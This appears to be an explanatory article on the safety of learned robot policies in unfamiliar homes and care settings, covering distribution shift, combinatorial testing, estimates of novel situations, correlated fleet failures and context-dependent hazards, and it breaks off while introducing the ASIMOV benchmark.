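# Robot safety in unfamiliar settings: why varied deployment makes it harder, and how robots handle uncertainty

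## How a learned robot policy works and what it has not seen

Robot safety in unfamiliar settings deals with accidental harm from robots working in places and situations their developers did not test. The concern is as old as mobile robots, but it has changed with the way engineers build robots. For decades, engineers programmed industrial arms position by position, and the arms repeated those movements. A growing number of robots instead run on a *policy*, a learned model that turns what the robot senses and the instruction it receives into movements. The policy is a neural network fitted to examples, and engineers mostly find out how it behaves in situations unlike those examples by trying it.

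Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use the term "generalist robot" for a machine that takes a task instruction and data from sensors, such as cameras and touch sensors, and acts on the world accordingly. Their running example is a home robot that cooks, cleans and makes repairs. This section introduces the vocabulary through one household chore, carrying a cup of hot tea from the kitchen counter to a table where somebody is sitting.

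### From demonstrations to movements

In imitation learning, an operator first demonstrates a task hundreds or thousands of times by steering the robot by remote control. A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands many times a second. A training program then feeds these recordings to a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters until its output at each moment is close to what the operator did next. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, credits large-scale learning of this kind with the most compelling results so far in general-purpose robot manipulation.

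Each recorded moment has an observation *o*, an instruction *l* and the operator's action *a*. Training adjusts the parameters of the policy π to make the average gap between π(*o*, *l*) and *a* as small as possible over the whole dataset. The formula has no terms for heat, spills or people, so any care the robot takes with hot tea comes from imitating operators who were careful. Because the formula is an average, a situation that makes up a thousandth of the recordings contributes about a thousandth of the score, so a policy can handle that situation badly and still have a small average gap.

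Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers take a model pretrained on images and text, much of it from the web, and train it further on robot demonstrations. A VLA takes in camera images, a written instruction ("take the tea to the table") and usually the current joint positions, and outputs numbers that the motors can follow. A common format for a single arm has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Pretraining helps the tea robot pick out a mug unlike any in its demonstrations, because the web has many pictures of mugs. It probably helps much less with how a full mug behaves when the arm brakes hard, because photographs and captions rarely show this.

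A VLA usually outputs a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, which often covers about a second. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, takes new images and computes the next one. A large network needs time for each computation, and chunks let the arm keep moving in the meantime. Chunks also help when demonstrators moved differently. If half of them went left round a chair and half went right, a policy that chose again at every instant could waver between the two and run into the chair, whereas a chunk commits it to one side for a while.

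The policy cannot respond to changes during the short time between camera images. If a child runs into the kitchen just after the cameras take an image, the policy does not account for the child until the next one. A separate force limit in the motors may still stop the arm, but it will not prevent the tea from spilling.

### Training distribution, distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs

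Suppose the operators recorded a thousand demonstrations in one test kitchen, by daylight, with white mugs three-quarters full, on a dry tiled floor, with the drinker sitting still. The *training distribution* is the range of situations in that data and how often each occurs. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if the training distribution covers it barely or not at all.

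Distribution shift and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. If one demonstration in twenty had a mug filled to the brim, and the robot's owner fills every mug to the brim, the distribution has shifted a good deal, but no single mug is OOD. A glass with no handle would be OOD. The boundary is also vaguer than the definition suggests. Strictly speaking, every camera image is new, because no two match pixel for pixel, so what matters is whether an image is new in a way that should change the robot's movement.

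For the tea robot, the main kinds of shift look like this:

- Lighting and background: the owner wants tea at ten in the evening, by the light of one lamp.
- Object shape: the mugs in the data had handles, and tonight's cup has none.
- Layout: the table stands round a corner, behind a chair somebody has left pulled out.
- Wording of the instruction: every recording carried the text "take the tea to the table", and the owner says "I'll have it over there, thanks".
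- Physical properties such as friction: someone has just mopped, and the wheels grip less than they did on dry tile.
- The behaviour of people: the drinker reaches for the cup while the arm is still moving.

These changes differ in how much they affect the policy's input. The lamp changes nearly every pixel of every image, but the right movement stays the same. The robot has to brake earlier on the mopped floor, even though the images may hardly change. How strange a scene looks to a camera is therefore a poor guide to how much trouble it will cause. A policy can also succeed when its input is OOD. Policies often handle an unfamiliar cup and sometimes drop a familiar one, and how often each happens has to be measured.

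Shift can also occur when nothing in the kitchen changes, because the robot's own small errors can bring it into positions that no operator recorded. Agia lists such compounding errors, along with open-ended variability and distribution shift, among the things that undermine learned policies in use.

Simple arithmetic shows why the length of a task matters. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. Suppose a rollout takes 100 chunks, and at each one there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robot strays into unrecorded positions and does not return. Then roughly one rollout in ten strays (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and one that strays spends on average about half its length outside the data. Averaged over all rollouts, that is about 5 chunks in every 100. If the robot returned immediately after each error, the average would be 0.1. Doubling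 the length of the task nearly quadruples the average number of chunks spent outside the data. It is pessimistic to assume that the robot never returns, since policies do recover from some slips, but the usual training data contains few examples of recovery. As Sinha and colleagues point out, developers mostly collect and release expert demonstrations that ended in success. Such a dataset doesn't show tea already slopping over the rim or how to respond to it.

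A policy could also be trained on recordings of dangerous situations, but Sinha and colleagues warn that collecting representative ones may require putting people and robots in harm's way. They consider this trade-off between representative data and safety largely unexplored.

### Failure, hazard and harm

A *failure* is a task the robot does not complete. A *hazard* is a condition that could injure someone or damage something, and *harm* is the injury or damage itself. People often confuse the three in everyday talk about robot safety.

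Completing a task doesn't mean a robot has acted safely. If a robot carrying tea stops at a closed door until its time runs out, it fails the task but hurts nobody. If it sets the cup down upright and without spilling, but at the edge of a table next to a two-year-old, the scorer records a success. The cup is still a hazard, and whether harm follows depends on what the child does next. Sinha and colleagues give a milder case in which the harm comes during the task. A robot told to pick up a bag of chips does so, but grips it so hard that it crushes the chips.

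Robotics has a precise definition of safety that works well for collisions and falls. Engineers define a set of physical states as unsafe, such as the arm overlapping a person's body or the robot lying on its side, and design the controller to avoid them. The cup at the table's edge fits this definition poorly, because the toddler and the hot tea make its position dangerous. This is a contextual hazard, one that depends on what objects, people and past events mean in the situation as well as on positions, speeds and forces.

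The distinction between failure and harm matters when interpreting a success rate, which counts failures but doesn't measure harm. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, an essay in the newsletter AI Policy Perspectives, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day. It will make 100 mistakes a day, which they say could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't give a rate of harm for either place. Most of the 100 mistakes may be fumbled grasps that the robot tries again. A robot that makes far fewer mistakes could still do more damage if those mistakes involve boiling water near people. Estimating harm therefore also requires knowing what was near the robot when it failed.

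### The cage and the kitchen

The traditional factory robot avoids nearly all of this. It works behind a fence, and opening the gate stops its motion. Parts arrive in the same place and orientation, under the same lights. Its program doesn't account for people because nobody is inside the fence while it runs. Dropping a part may be expensive, but the fence keeps the part from injuring anyone. Safety here depends much more on the enclosure than on the robot's competence.

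A robot in a home can't be fenced off, because it has to work around people. It also has to work among objects that nobody chose with a robot in mind and that people often move. Much of the protection that an enclosure used to provide now has to come from the robot's own behaviour.

The contrast is a little too neat, because some industrial robots work next to people. JST's *Global shipments of robots that support industry will reach 680,000 units* (2024) describes a collaborative robot as an industrial robot designed for direct interaction with humans in a "defined collaborative workspace". Because that workspace has a set boundary, people can study what goes on inside it, which they can't do for all the kitchens a household robot might enter.

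### Where robots are in late 2026

Rachman and colleagues write that most robots now deployed are single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs such as spray-painting cars, and they put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million. That matches the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which reports a record 5 million units in operation in 2025 and more than 600,000 installed that year. Their essay links to the federation's release from a year earlier, *World Robotics 2025 report*, which gives 4,664,000 for 2024. Adding the 9% growth reported for 2025 brings that to about 5.08 million, consistent with the later release.

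The essay's humanoid figures are less reliable. It says about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and gives a projection of 82,000 for 2026, linking to a press release from Yano Research Institute, a Japanese market research firm. Other firms' counts roughly match the 2024 figure. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports that fewer than 2,000 were produced in 2024. CGTN (2026) cites a count by the research firm IDC of about 18,000 shipped in 2025, up 508% from 2024, which implies close to 3,000 in 2024.

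The forecast of 82,000 looks high, though Bank of America expects 90,000, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, so reaching 82,000 would take about 60,000 more in the second half. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 for the same six months and gives a projection of 60,000 for the whole year. According to I-Connect007, Berg Insight estimates 16,000 for all of 2026, fewer than either half-year count.

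Totals for 2025 differ partly because each firm defines a humanoid differently. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* gives about 7,000, but includes only full-size machines, above 140 cm, meant for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. The market research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Interact Analysis' figure of over 20,000 covers robots produced, whether or not they had been put to work.

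How the robots are used after delivery bears more directly on safety, but the sources disagree about it. Counterpoint Research puts more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 under entertainment, performance, data production and research, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The figures may differ because TechNode counts a robot hired to dance at a trade fair as commercial, while Counterpoint counts it as entertainment.

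The details tend to support Counterpoint's picture. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". Her federation adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, which does little to test a learned policy.

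None of these counts shows how many robots run a learned policy, which is the number that would matter most here. The number of humanoids is a rough stand-in at best, since a learned policy can also control a tabletop arm or a wheeled cart. Homes already have many simpler robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, from a sample of suppliers that it does not scale up to the whole industry. Most are mass-market household machines, and a robot vacuum cleaner that misjudges a chair leg can do less harm than a robot that makes the same mistake while carrying boiling tea. Rachman and colleagues found only prototypes of humanoids that tidy a home. They quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who now expects robots in daily life in five to ten years.

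## The argument that more varied use makes safety harder to establish

A robot that tidied homes or carried meals round hospitals would work in thousands of different places, unlike a single-purpose factory robot. Several groups of roboticists argue that this would make its safety harder to establish. The concern goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning and illustrated them with a fictional robot that cleans an office. One was distribution shift. A robot that had learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors could do a lot of harm with them in an office. The office might also have pets, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash it with soap.

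Amodei and colleagues named three trends that could make such accidents a bigger problem. Systems that learn by trial and error interact closely with their surroundings, systems and their environments were becoming more complex, and systems were acting with less human control. They called each trend a possible amplifier and did not try to measure its effect. Spelled out in more detail than they gave it, the argument about variety has five premises:

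1. Tests support claims only about situations like the ones tested.
2. The features of a situation combine, so there are far more situations than anyone can test.
3. Most of these situations are rare, but together they make up a noticeable share of use.
4. Use at scale turns small error rates into regular events.
5. Robots that run the same policy have the same blind spots, so many of them can fail in the same way.

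The conclusion is that safety gets harder to establish as a robot's situations become more varied. Some premises support this much better than others, and the last two would be true even if all robots worked in identical rooms.

### What a test result covers

A developer who runs the tea-carrying robot 1,000 times in one kitchen learns how often it succeeds in that kitchen. To apply the result to other kitchens, the developer has to assume they are similar in the ways that affect the robot. *Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that developers need to measure the range of possible inputs to show that their tests adequately cover real conditions.

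Programmers of conventional software have another kind of evidence, because they can check how much of the code their tests have run. For life-critical aviation software, the tests must produce every possible outcome of every decision in the code. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that this criterion doesn't fit neural networks, and ask what even perfect code coverage would show about the response to a rare input. A typical network does the same multiplications and additions whether the camera shows a mug or a cat, so one image can exercise nearly all of its code.

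The premise holds for safety claims that rest on test results alone, but not for every safety claim. An engineer can establish from a motor's design and a few measurements that it can't push harder than 50 newtons, and that limit holds in any kitchen. The robot's braking distance on a wet floor can be calculated from its speed and the friction, even if nobody has tested that floor. Most claims about what a learned policy will do, however, rest on test results alone, because nobody has a theory that predicts its movements in an untested kitchen.

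Statisticians can sometimes carry results from one mix of conditions to another by reweighting them. If dim kitchens make up 5% of the tests but 20% of real use, each result from a dim kitchen counts four times. Amodei and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this method. The weighted result is very unreliable unless the tests already resemble real use. The method also assumes that the same input calls for the same output in both places, which they call a very strong and untestable assumption. The mopped floor breaks this assumption because it can look the same as a dry one.

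### How conditions combine

Suppose ten features of a kitchen affect how the robot carries tea, such as the lighting, the floor, the shape of the cup and where people are standing, and each can take five values. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different situations. At two minutes each, one robot working day and night would need about 37 years to try them all once. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of growth "task-space explosion" and argues that it makes exhaustive testing infeasible for robots in open-ended settings.

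Software testers have faced the same problem for decades and have a good solution. Trying every situation is necessary only if failures depend on all ten features at once. If a failure needs just two values together, such as dim light and a glass cup, testing every pair of values is enough. For *n* features with *v* values each, NIST gives the number of combinations of *t* values as *v*ᵗ × C(*n*, *t*), where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* features out of *n*. For ten features with five values each, there are 5² × 45 = 1,125 pairs. Each test includes a value for all ten features, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 25 tests, and a well-chosen set of a few dozen, called a covering array, is enough.

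The number of tests in a covering array grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, so it rises slowly as factors are added. Going from ten factors to a hundred raises the number of possible situations from about ten million to a number with 70 digits, but only about doubles the number of tests. NIST recommends the method for self-driving cars, on the grounds that it efficiently tests rare combinations that traditional tests would very probably miss.

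All of this depends on failures needing only a few factors together, and the evidence for that comes from studies of conventional software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a 2004 paper by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo showed that one or two factors trigger most failures across several kinds of software. The paper found no failure that needed more than six factors, and NIST reports that nobody has found one since. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures, a pair of values caused another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90% in total.

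Testing only pairs of values is therefore not enough. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, but adds that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. With ten factors that each have five possible values, covering every combination of four values takes at least 625 tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least 15,625. Practical test sets are larger than these minimums, but 15,625 two-minute tests run back to back would take only about three weeks.

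The idea that most failures need only a few changes together is doubtful for learned policies. *TestifAI* (2026) treats it as an assumption of combinatorial testing. In conventional software, failures often come from conditions that a programmer wrote, such as "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2", and programmers rarely write conditions with seven parts. A neural network has no such list of conditions, and its output can depend on thousands of pixels at once.

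The method also has practical problems. It needs a finite set of values for each factor, so a tester has to divide continuous quantities into steps, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. A policy that fails only in a narrow range of light levels between two steps would pass. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises combinatorial approaches for ignoring the statistical nature of AI systems. If a policy fails one time in ten on some combination, it will pass a single test of that combination nine times in ten.

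The most direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about images, which resemble the models that developers turn into VLAs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) took 1,500 questions about photographs and changed the images in five ways, such as blurring them, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each kind of change had four strengths, so every question had 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the image was blurred or only the question had some wrong letters, but answered "Brown" when both were changed.

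They then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL had 540 such questions, and it failed 155 of them (28.7%) under at least one combination of changes. Qwen3-VL, a newer model, failed 170 out of 658 (25.8%). A covering array of 25 tests, designed to include every pair of values, found only 53% and 57% of the affected questions. That was better than 25 random combinations, which found about 43%, but worse than trying the strongest changes first, which found 65% and 68%.

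Wan and Wang also show that the number of factors in a failure depends on how the tester counts them. If the altered image is one factor and the altered wording is another, every failure involves two factors, but covering all pairs means running all 400 combinations. If the kind and strength of each change count separately, there are four factors and 25 tests cover all pairs, but they miss many failures. The rule that failures need only a few factors is therefore less useful, because the tester must still decide how to divide the situation into factors.

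These results shouldn't be applied to robots too directly. The models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a robot takes new images as it moves, so it has chances to correct a mistake. The failures were also rare. On questions that had passed all the single-change tests, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. But conditions in a home tend to persist. If a household uses the same lamp and glass every evening and the policy fails on that pair, the failure will recur every evening, even if the combination is rare in the test set.

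Covering arrays weaken the argument from numbers, since nearly ten million situations don't require nearly ten million tests. But they don't help with factors nobody thought to include. A tester who lists lighting, floors and cups, but not pets, can cover every combination on the list without learning how the robot behaves around a cat.

### How often something new turns up

Any one unusual situation, such as a guest holding out a thermos lid instead of a cup, may be very unlikely. But there are so many such situations that a robot may meet one quite often. A simple formula estimates how often, using only a record of what has happened so far.

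The formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a log of *N* tasks contains *n*₁ types of task that occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next task is of a type not in the log is *n*₁/*N*. This is because, if we remove each task from the log in turn, its type is missing from the remaining tasks only when that type occurred once. That happens for *n*₁ of the *N* tasks, and the next task should be of a new type about as often.

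If 300 task types occur only once in a log of 10,000 tasks, the estimated chance that a new task is of a type not in the log is 300/10,000, or 3%. A fleet of 1,000 robots doing 20 tasks each per day performs 20,000 tasks, so about 600 tasks a day would be of types not in the log. Some of those 600 would share a type.

The 3% figure depends on how narrow the task types are. If "carrying a drink" is one type, few tasks will be new, but if each cup shape is a separate type, many will be. A robot also won't necessarily fail at a new type of task.

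*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second point by counting new types of failure instead of new situations. A developer can treat a failure as new if none of the fixes already made would have dealt with it. The usual error margins are valid only if the developer chooses the number of tests in advance, because a developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. The paper's method gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks.

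They tested it on records of AI agents writing software, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. With every failure correctly identified, certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. If a robot needed the same number of trials, at ten minutes each including the time to reset the scene, it would have to work around the clock for three weeks, and a 10% limit would be far too loose for a home. Robots might need more or fewer trials, depending on how many kinds of failure there are and how common each one is.

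Both the original estimate and the newer method require the logged cases to be independent draws from the same mix of situations that the robot will meet later. A new kind of site breaks this condition. Suppose all 10,000 tasks come from private flats, and the company then places robots in care homes, where residents have walking frames, oxygen tubes and medicine trolleys that hardly ever appear in the log. The 3% may still be right for flats, but it can't be used to estimate how often a robot will meet something new in a care home.

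Li and colleagues can allow for a difference between testing and use if it is known and limited. They weight each case by how much more common it is in use than in testing, much as in the example of dim kitchens. A task that is ten times as common in care homes as in the test flats counts ten times. This doesn't work for a task that never occurs in the flats, because testing there produces no cases to weight.

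A milder version of the problem can arise even among sites of the same kind. If the 10,000 tasks come from only 50 flats, they are not independent samples, because the same furniture, people and habits recur in each flat. A type that appears 200 times in the log may come from a single household. The estimate then applies to the next task in those 50 flats, and the share of new types is probably higher in a flat outside the sample.

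### Small error rates in a large fleet

The fleet of 1,000 robots performs about 7.3 million tasks a year, so a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per task would happen about seven times a year. If the developer had tested the robot on 10,000 tasks before deployment, the chance of seeing that failure would have been about 1%. Sinha and colleagues expect thousands of generalist robots in homes and city infrastructure, so a fleet of 1,000 is a modest assumption.

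The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the amount of use, not the variety. A thousand identical factory arms repeating one movement would also produce a one-in-a-million failure several times a year. Variety matters only if it raises the error rate or makes the rate harder to measure.

A household whose robot does 20 tasks a day would expect a one-in-a-million failure about once in 137 years, no matter how many other households own the same robot. A regulator or manufacturer has good reason to care about seven accidents a year across all homes, but a larger fleet doesn't by itself make the robot more dangerous to its owner.

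### Failures that robots share

Engineers often reduce risk by using several independent parts, assuming they are unlikely to fail together. Robots that run copies of the same policy aren't independent in this way. Their networks have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they respond identically or almost identically to the same input. If one robot mistakes a new design of glass kettle for empty space, the others probably will too.

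Shared weights can change how failures cluster without changing their average number. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is less than one in a million. At the other extreme, a single shared cause makes every robot fail on one day in a thousand and none on the other days. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 robots fail at once, which is more than any company has the repair teams to handle.

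Clustering also makes a clean record less informative. If failures were independent, 100 days without one would be practically impossible at that failure rate, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the real rate was lower. If the robots all failed on the same day, the chance of 100 clean days would be about 90%. The company could then record 100,000 robot-days without a failure and learn very little about the shared fault.

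Real fleets lie between these extremes. Robots fail together only if they also meet the same trigger at about the same time, such as a software update or a product that thousands of people buy in the same week. Varied surroundings can help, because 1,000 robots in different homes are less likely to meet the same trigger on the same day than 1,000 robots in the identical rooms of a hotel chain. Shared weights also make repairs easier, because one corrected policy can go to every robot overnight. If each robot had a different policy, engineers would have to find a different set of faults in each one.

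Separately trained models can also share weaknesses. Wan and Wang ranked combinations of changes by how often each had caused failures in three of their models, then tested the fourth model in that order. For both Qwen models, the first 25 combinations revealed about 80% of the affected questions, nearly the same share as a ranking based on the model's own past failures. Similar kinds of combination caused failures across the models, though the models may not fail on the same questions. Still, buying robots from two manufacturers may provide less protection than it seems.

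### More failures, more kinds of failure and harder proof

People who say that more varied use makes safety harder can mean that it leads to more failures, leads to more kinds of failure, or makes safety harder to prove. Each can happen without the others, as three imaginary companies show.

If a company doubles its fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 robots and keeps them in the same sort of flats, the number of failures roughly doubles. The larger fleet meets few kinds of failure that the original would not have met eventually. Safety also becomes easier to prove, because the company collects twice as much relevant data each day.

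Another company keeps its 1,000 robots but moves half of them from flats to care homes. The number of failures may hardly change, since wide corridors and level floors could make up for the unfamiliar equipment. But new kinds of failure are likely, and the company's test results now apply to only half of its fleet.

The last company puts robots in care homes, where its policy happens to work without any failures. On the first day, the company still can't show that the robots are safe, because it has only tested them in flats.

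The argument best supports the claim that varied use makes safety harder to prove. It also gives some reason to expect more kinds of failure, but how many more depends on how well the robots' policies work in unfamiliar conditions, and training on more varied data might help a good deal. It gives the least support to the claim that variety raises the total number of failures, which depends mainly on how much people use the robots and how reliable the robots are in the most common situations.

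### Objections

One objection is that most failures are harmless. Suppose the policy fails on 5% of the fleet's 600 new tasks each day, and 1% of those failures could injure someone. That is about one dangerous failure every three days. Injuries would be much rarer if people are seldom close enough to get hurt.

This is a fair correction to the figure of 600, which measures only unfamiliarity. But someone still has to establish that the dangerous share is 1%, and a share measured in flats may not hold in care homes. The share is also hard to measure. Kim and colleagues point out that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, and argue that rare but critical failures dominate the overall risk. For example, a developer could record thousands of dropped socks without learning how often the robot will drop a pan of boiling water.

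The best objection is that a few physical limits can protect people in every setting. If the motors cannot exceed a certain force and the arm slows down whenever a person is near, the protection does not depend on which kitchen the robot is in. Sinha and colleagues write that methods for physical safety provide strong assurances and already work on vehicles, drones and walking robots. Amodei and colleagues also note that unwanted side effects can be similar across different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a safeguard that works for one may work for the other.

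Such limits remove all or nearly all of a large group of injuries from the argument. They still depend somewhat on the setting, because a robot can slow down near people only if it detects them, and its sensors may do this less well in an unfamiliar room. Kim and colleagues add that physical safeguards need unsafe states defined in advance and an accurate enough model of how the robot moves. Limits also make a robot less useful, since one too weak to hurt anyone may be too weak to lift a full saucepan.

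Amodei and colleagues discuss a robot helicopter whose designers program it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They say this approach works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. In a home, many harmful actions are slow and gentle. The robot that washes a cat with floor soap may stay within every limit on speed and force, because the hazard comes from using that soap on a cat.

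The last objection is that a fleet becomes safer with experience, because developers log every new case, fix the problem, and update all 1,000 robots. Li and colleagues prove that as cases accumulate, the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure can only fall, and that under their assumptions it approaches zero.

How quickly the unseen share falls depends on how rare the remaining types are. The log of 10,000 tasks with 300 types seen once is what we would expect if there were 30,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in a million per task. The fleet performs a million tasks in 50 days, which would reduce the unseen share from 3% to about 1.1%. Within a year it would be close to zero. But the same log would be just as typical if there were 30 million types, each with a probability of one in a billion, and then the unseen share would still be almost 3% after a year. The estimate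 therefore gives the present share of new cases but is little help in predicting whether a year of experience will reduce it.

Fleet learning therefore works well for problems that are uncommon in one home but common across the fleet, and a larger fleet finds them sooner. It works less well for serious accidents, because developers can learn from each kind only after it has happened in someone's home. The robot or its owner also has to notice and report the failure, which is easy for a broken cup and harder for a medicine bottle left within a child's reach.

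The mathematical result also assumes a fixed mix of situations and a system whose behaviour doesn't change from one test to the next. The mix changes when the company expands into care homes, and the behaviour changes when it retrains the policy. A policy that has learned to handle glass kettles may have become worse at something it used to do well. The company can still use the log of old failures to test the new policy, but it can no longer count the old successes as successes of the retrained robot.

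## Hazards that depend on context

When a company moves its robots from flats to care homes, the robots encounter new things and must avoid more actions. For example, they must not roll over an oxygen tube or put a hot pan near one, rules that a robot in a flat rarely needs.

The number of rules can grow faster than the number of objects because many rules concern combinations. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs, and any pair might need a rule, such as not putting metal in a microwave or not mixing bleach with ammonia. Adding 20 kinds of object (10% more) adds 4,190 pairs (21% more). Most pairs are harmless, but the robot or its developer has to know which ones are not. Covering arrays can reduce the number of scenes to test, but a tester still has to know what would be dangerous in each scene.

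The same action can also be right in one place and wrong in another. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table. This may be a demolition robot's job, but it is a bad idea for a robot butler clearing the dinner plates.

### What a list of physical states leaves out

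Engineers can define a robot's physical safety as keeping its state *x* out of a set *F* of unsafe states. The state lists the quantities they track, such as joint angles, speeds and the positions of nearby people.

Sinha and colleagues give cases that this definition handles badly, such as a robot that serves peanuts to somebody with an allergy. Two dinners could have the same bowl, chairs and arm movements but differ in whether the guest is allergic. If *x* contains only positions, speeds and forces, it is identical at both dinners. Either *F* includes this state, and the robot can never serve peanuts to anyone, or *F* leaves it out, and the robot serves them to the allergic guest.

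A robot might also leave a blanket on a space heater. The heater may be off at the time, with nothing hot, nothing moving and nobody close. A fire may start hours later, when a thermostat switches the heater on. A program that monitors the robot only until the task ends would record a success.

An engineer could fix the definition by adding "the guest is allergic" and "the heater may switch on" to *x*. This is mathematically valid, but Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely challenging in practice to define a state that captures all such facts, and infeasible to list all the rules. The robot would also have to find out the facts, and a camera can't detect some of them, such as an allergy.

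Sinha and colleagues call this side of the problem semantic safety and place it on a spectrum with physical safety. Cases differ in how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to occur. A robot arm hitting somebody is near the physical end, and the blanket example is near the semantic end.

### The lamp cord and the paint cloth

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose owner asks it to move a desk lamp. The robot may have handled lamps and glassware before, but this time a glass pitcher stands close to the table's edge, and the cord has snagged on its handle. The robot finds a path on which its arm hits nothing and follows it correctly, but the cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table.

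This hazard is closer to the physical end of the spectrum than the peanuts, since a simulation that included the cord could predict the fall. But a check on the distance between the arm and the pitcher would not account for the cord. Tsai and colleagues distinguish two failures. The robot may not notice that the cord links the two objects, or it may notice and still pull, because it predicts the effect badly or doesn't use the prediction to limit its movement. A better view of the table would help only with the first failure. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, they suggest it look from another angle or ask the owner.

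A detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar input may miss this hazard, because the lamp, the pitcher and the table are all familiar. A cord that loops through the pitcher's handle may differ from one that runs behind it by only a thin strip of pixels, so the dangerous scene and the harmless one could get almost the same score. A detector sensitive enough to separate them might also raise an alarm at harmless changes, such as a moved spoon.

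The lamp example is a thought experiment, so it is an argument rather than a measurement. Tsai and colleagues suggest how to turn it into a test. The tester keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same, and changes only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A robot that understands the scene should behave differently in the two versions.

In their other example, even a perfect reading of the camera image would not be enough. A robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and something interrupts it while rinsing the cloth. Later, its owner asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so it looks the same whether or not it still has paint inside. A policy that acts only on the current image and instruction has to treat a clean cloth and a dirty one alike, however well it was trained, because its input is the same in both cases. A detector that sees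 only that image has the same problem. Paint on a chair is a small harm, but the harm could be more serious if the robot had used the cloth to wipe up raw chicken juice.

The robot therefore needs a memory of the cloth's condition, not just of its own actions. An entry that reads "cloth cleaned" may show only that the robot performed the cleaning motions. Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should remain barred from using the cloth until it has evidence about that same cloth, such as a new look at it unfolded or a person's confirmation.

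Existing systems do part of this. Safety Chip tracks rules over a sequence of actions and rejects actions that would break them, but it assumes that its information about the world is correct. SafeManip has a rule very similar to the one for the cloth. It forbids a contaminated tool from touching a clean surface until the robot has sanitised the tool. SafeManip gets its information about contamination from a simulator, and a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have that information.

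### How models do on written and pictured hazards

If people can't list all the rules, a model pretrained on a large part of the web might already have learned many of them. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure this. One part comes from a US surveillance system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from the emergency departments of around 100 hospitals. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn reports from 2023 into short situations with possible actions. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and the students are about to change classes. The model under test has to judge whether leaving without putting up warning signs is undesirable.

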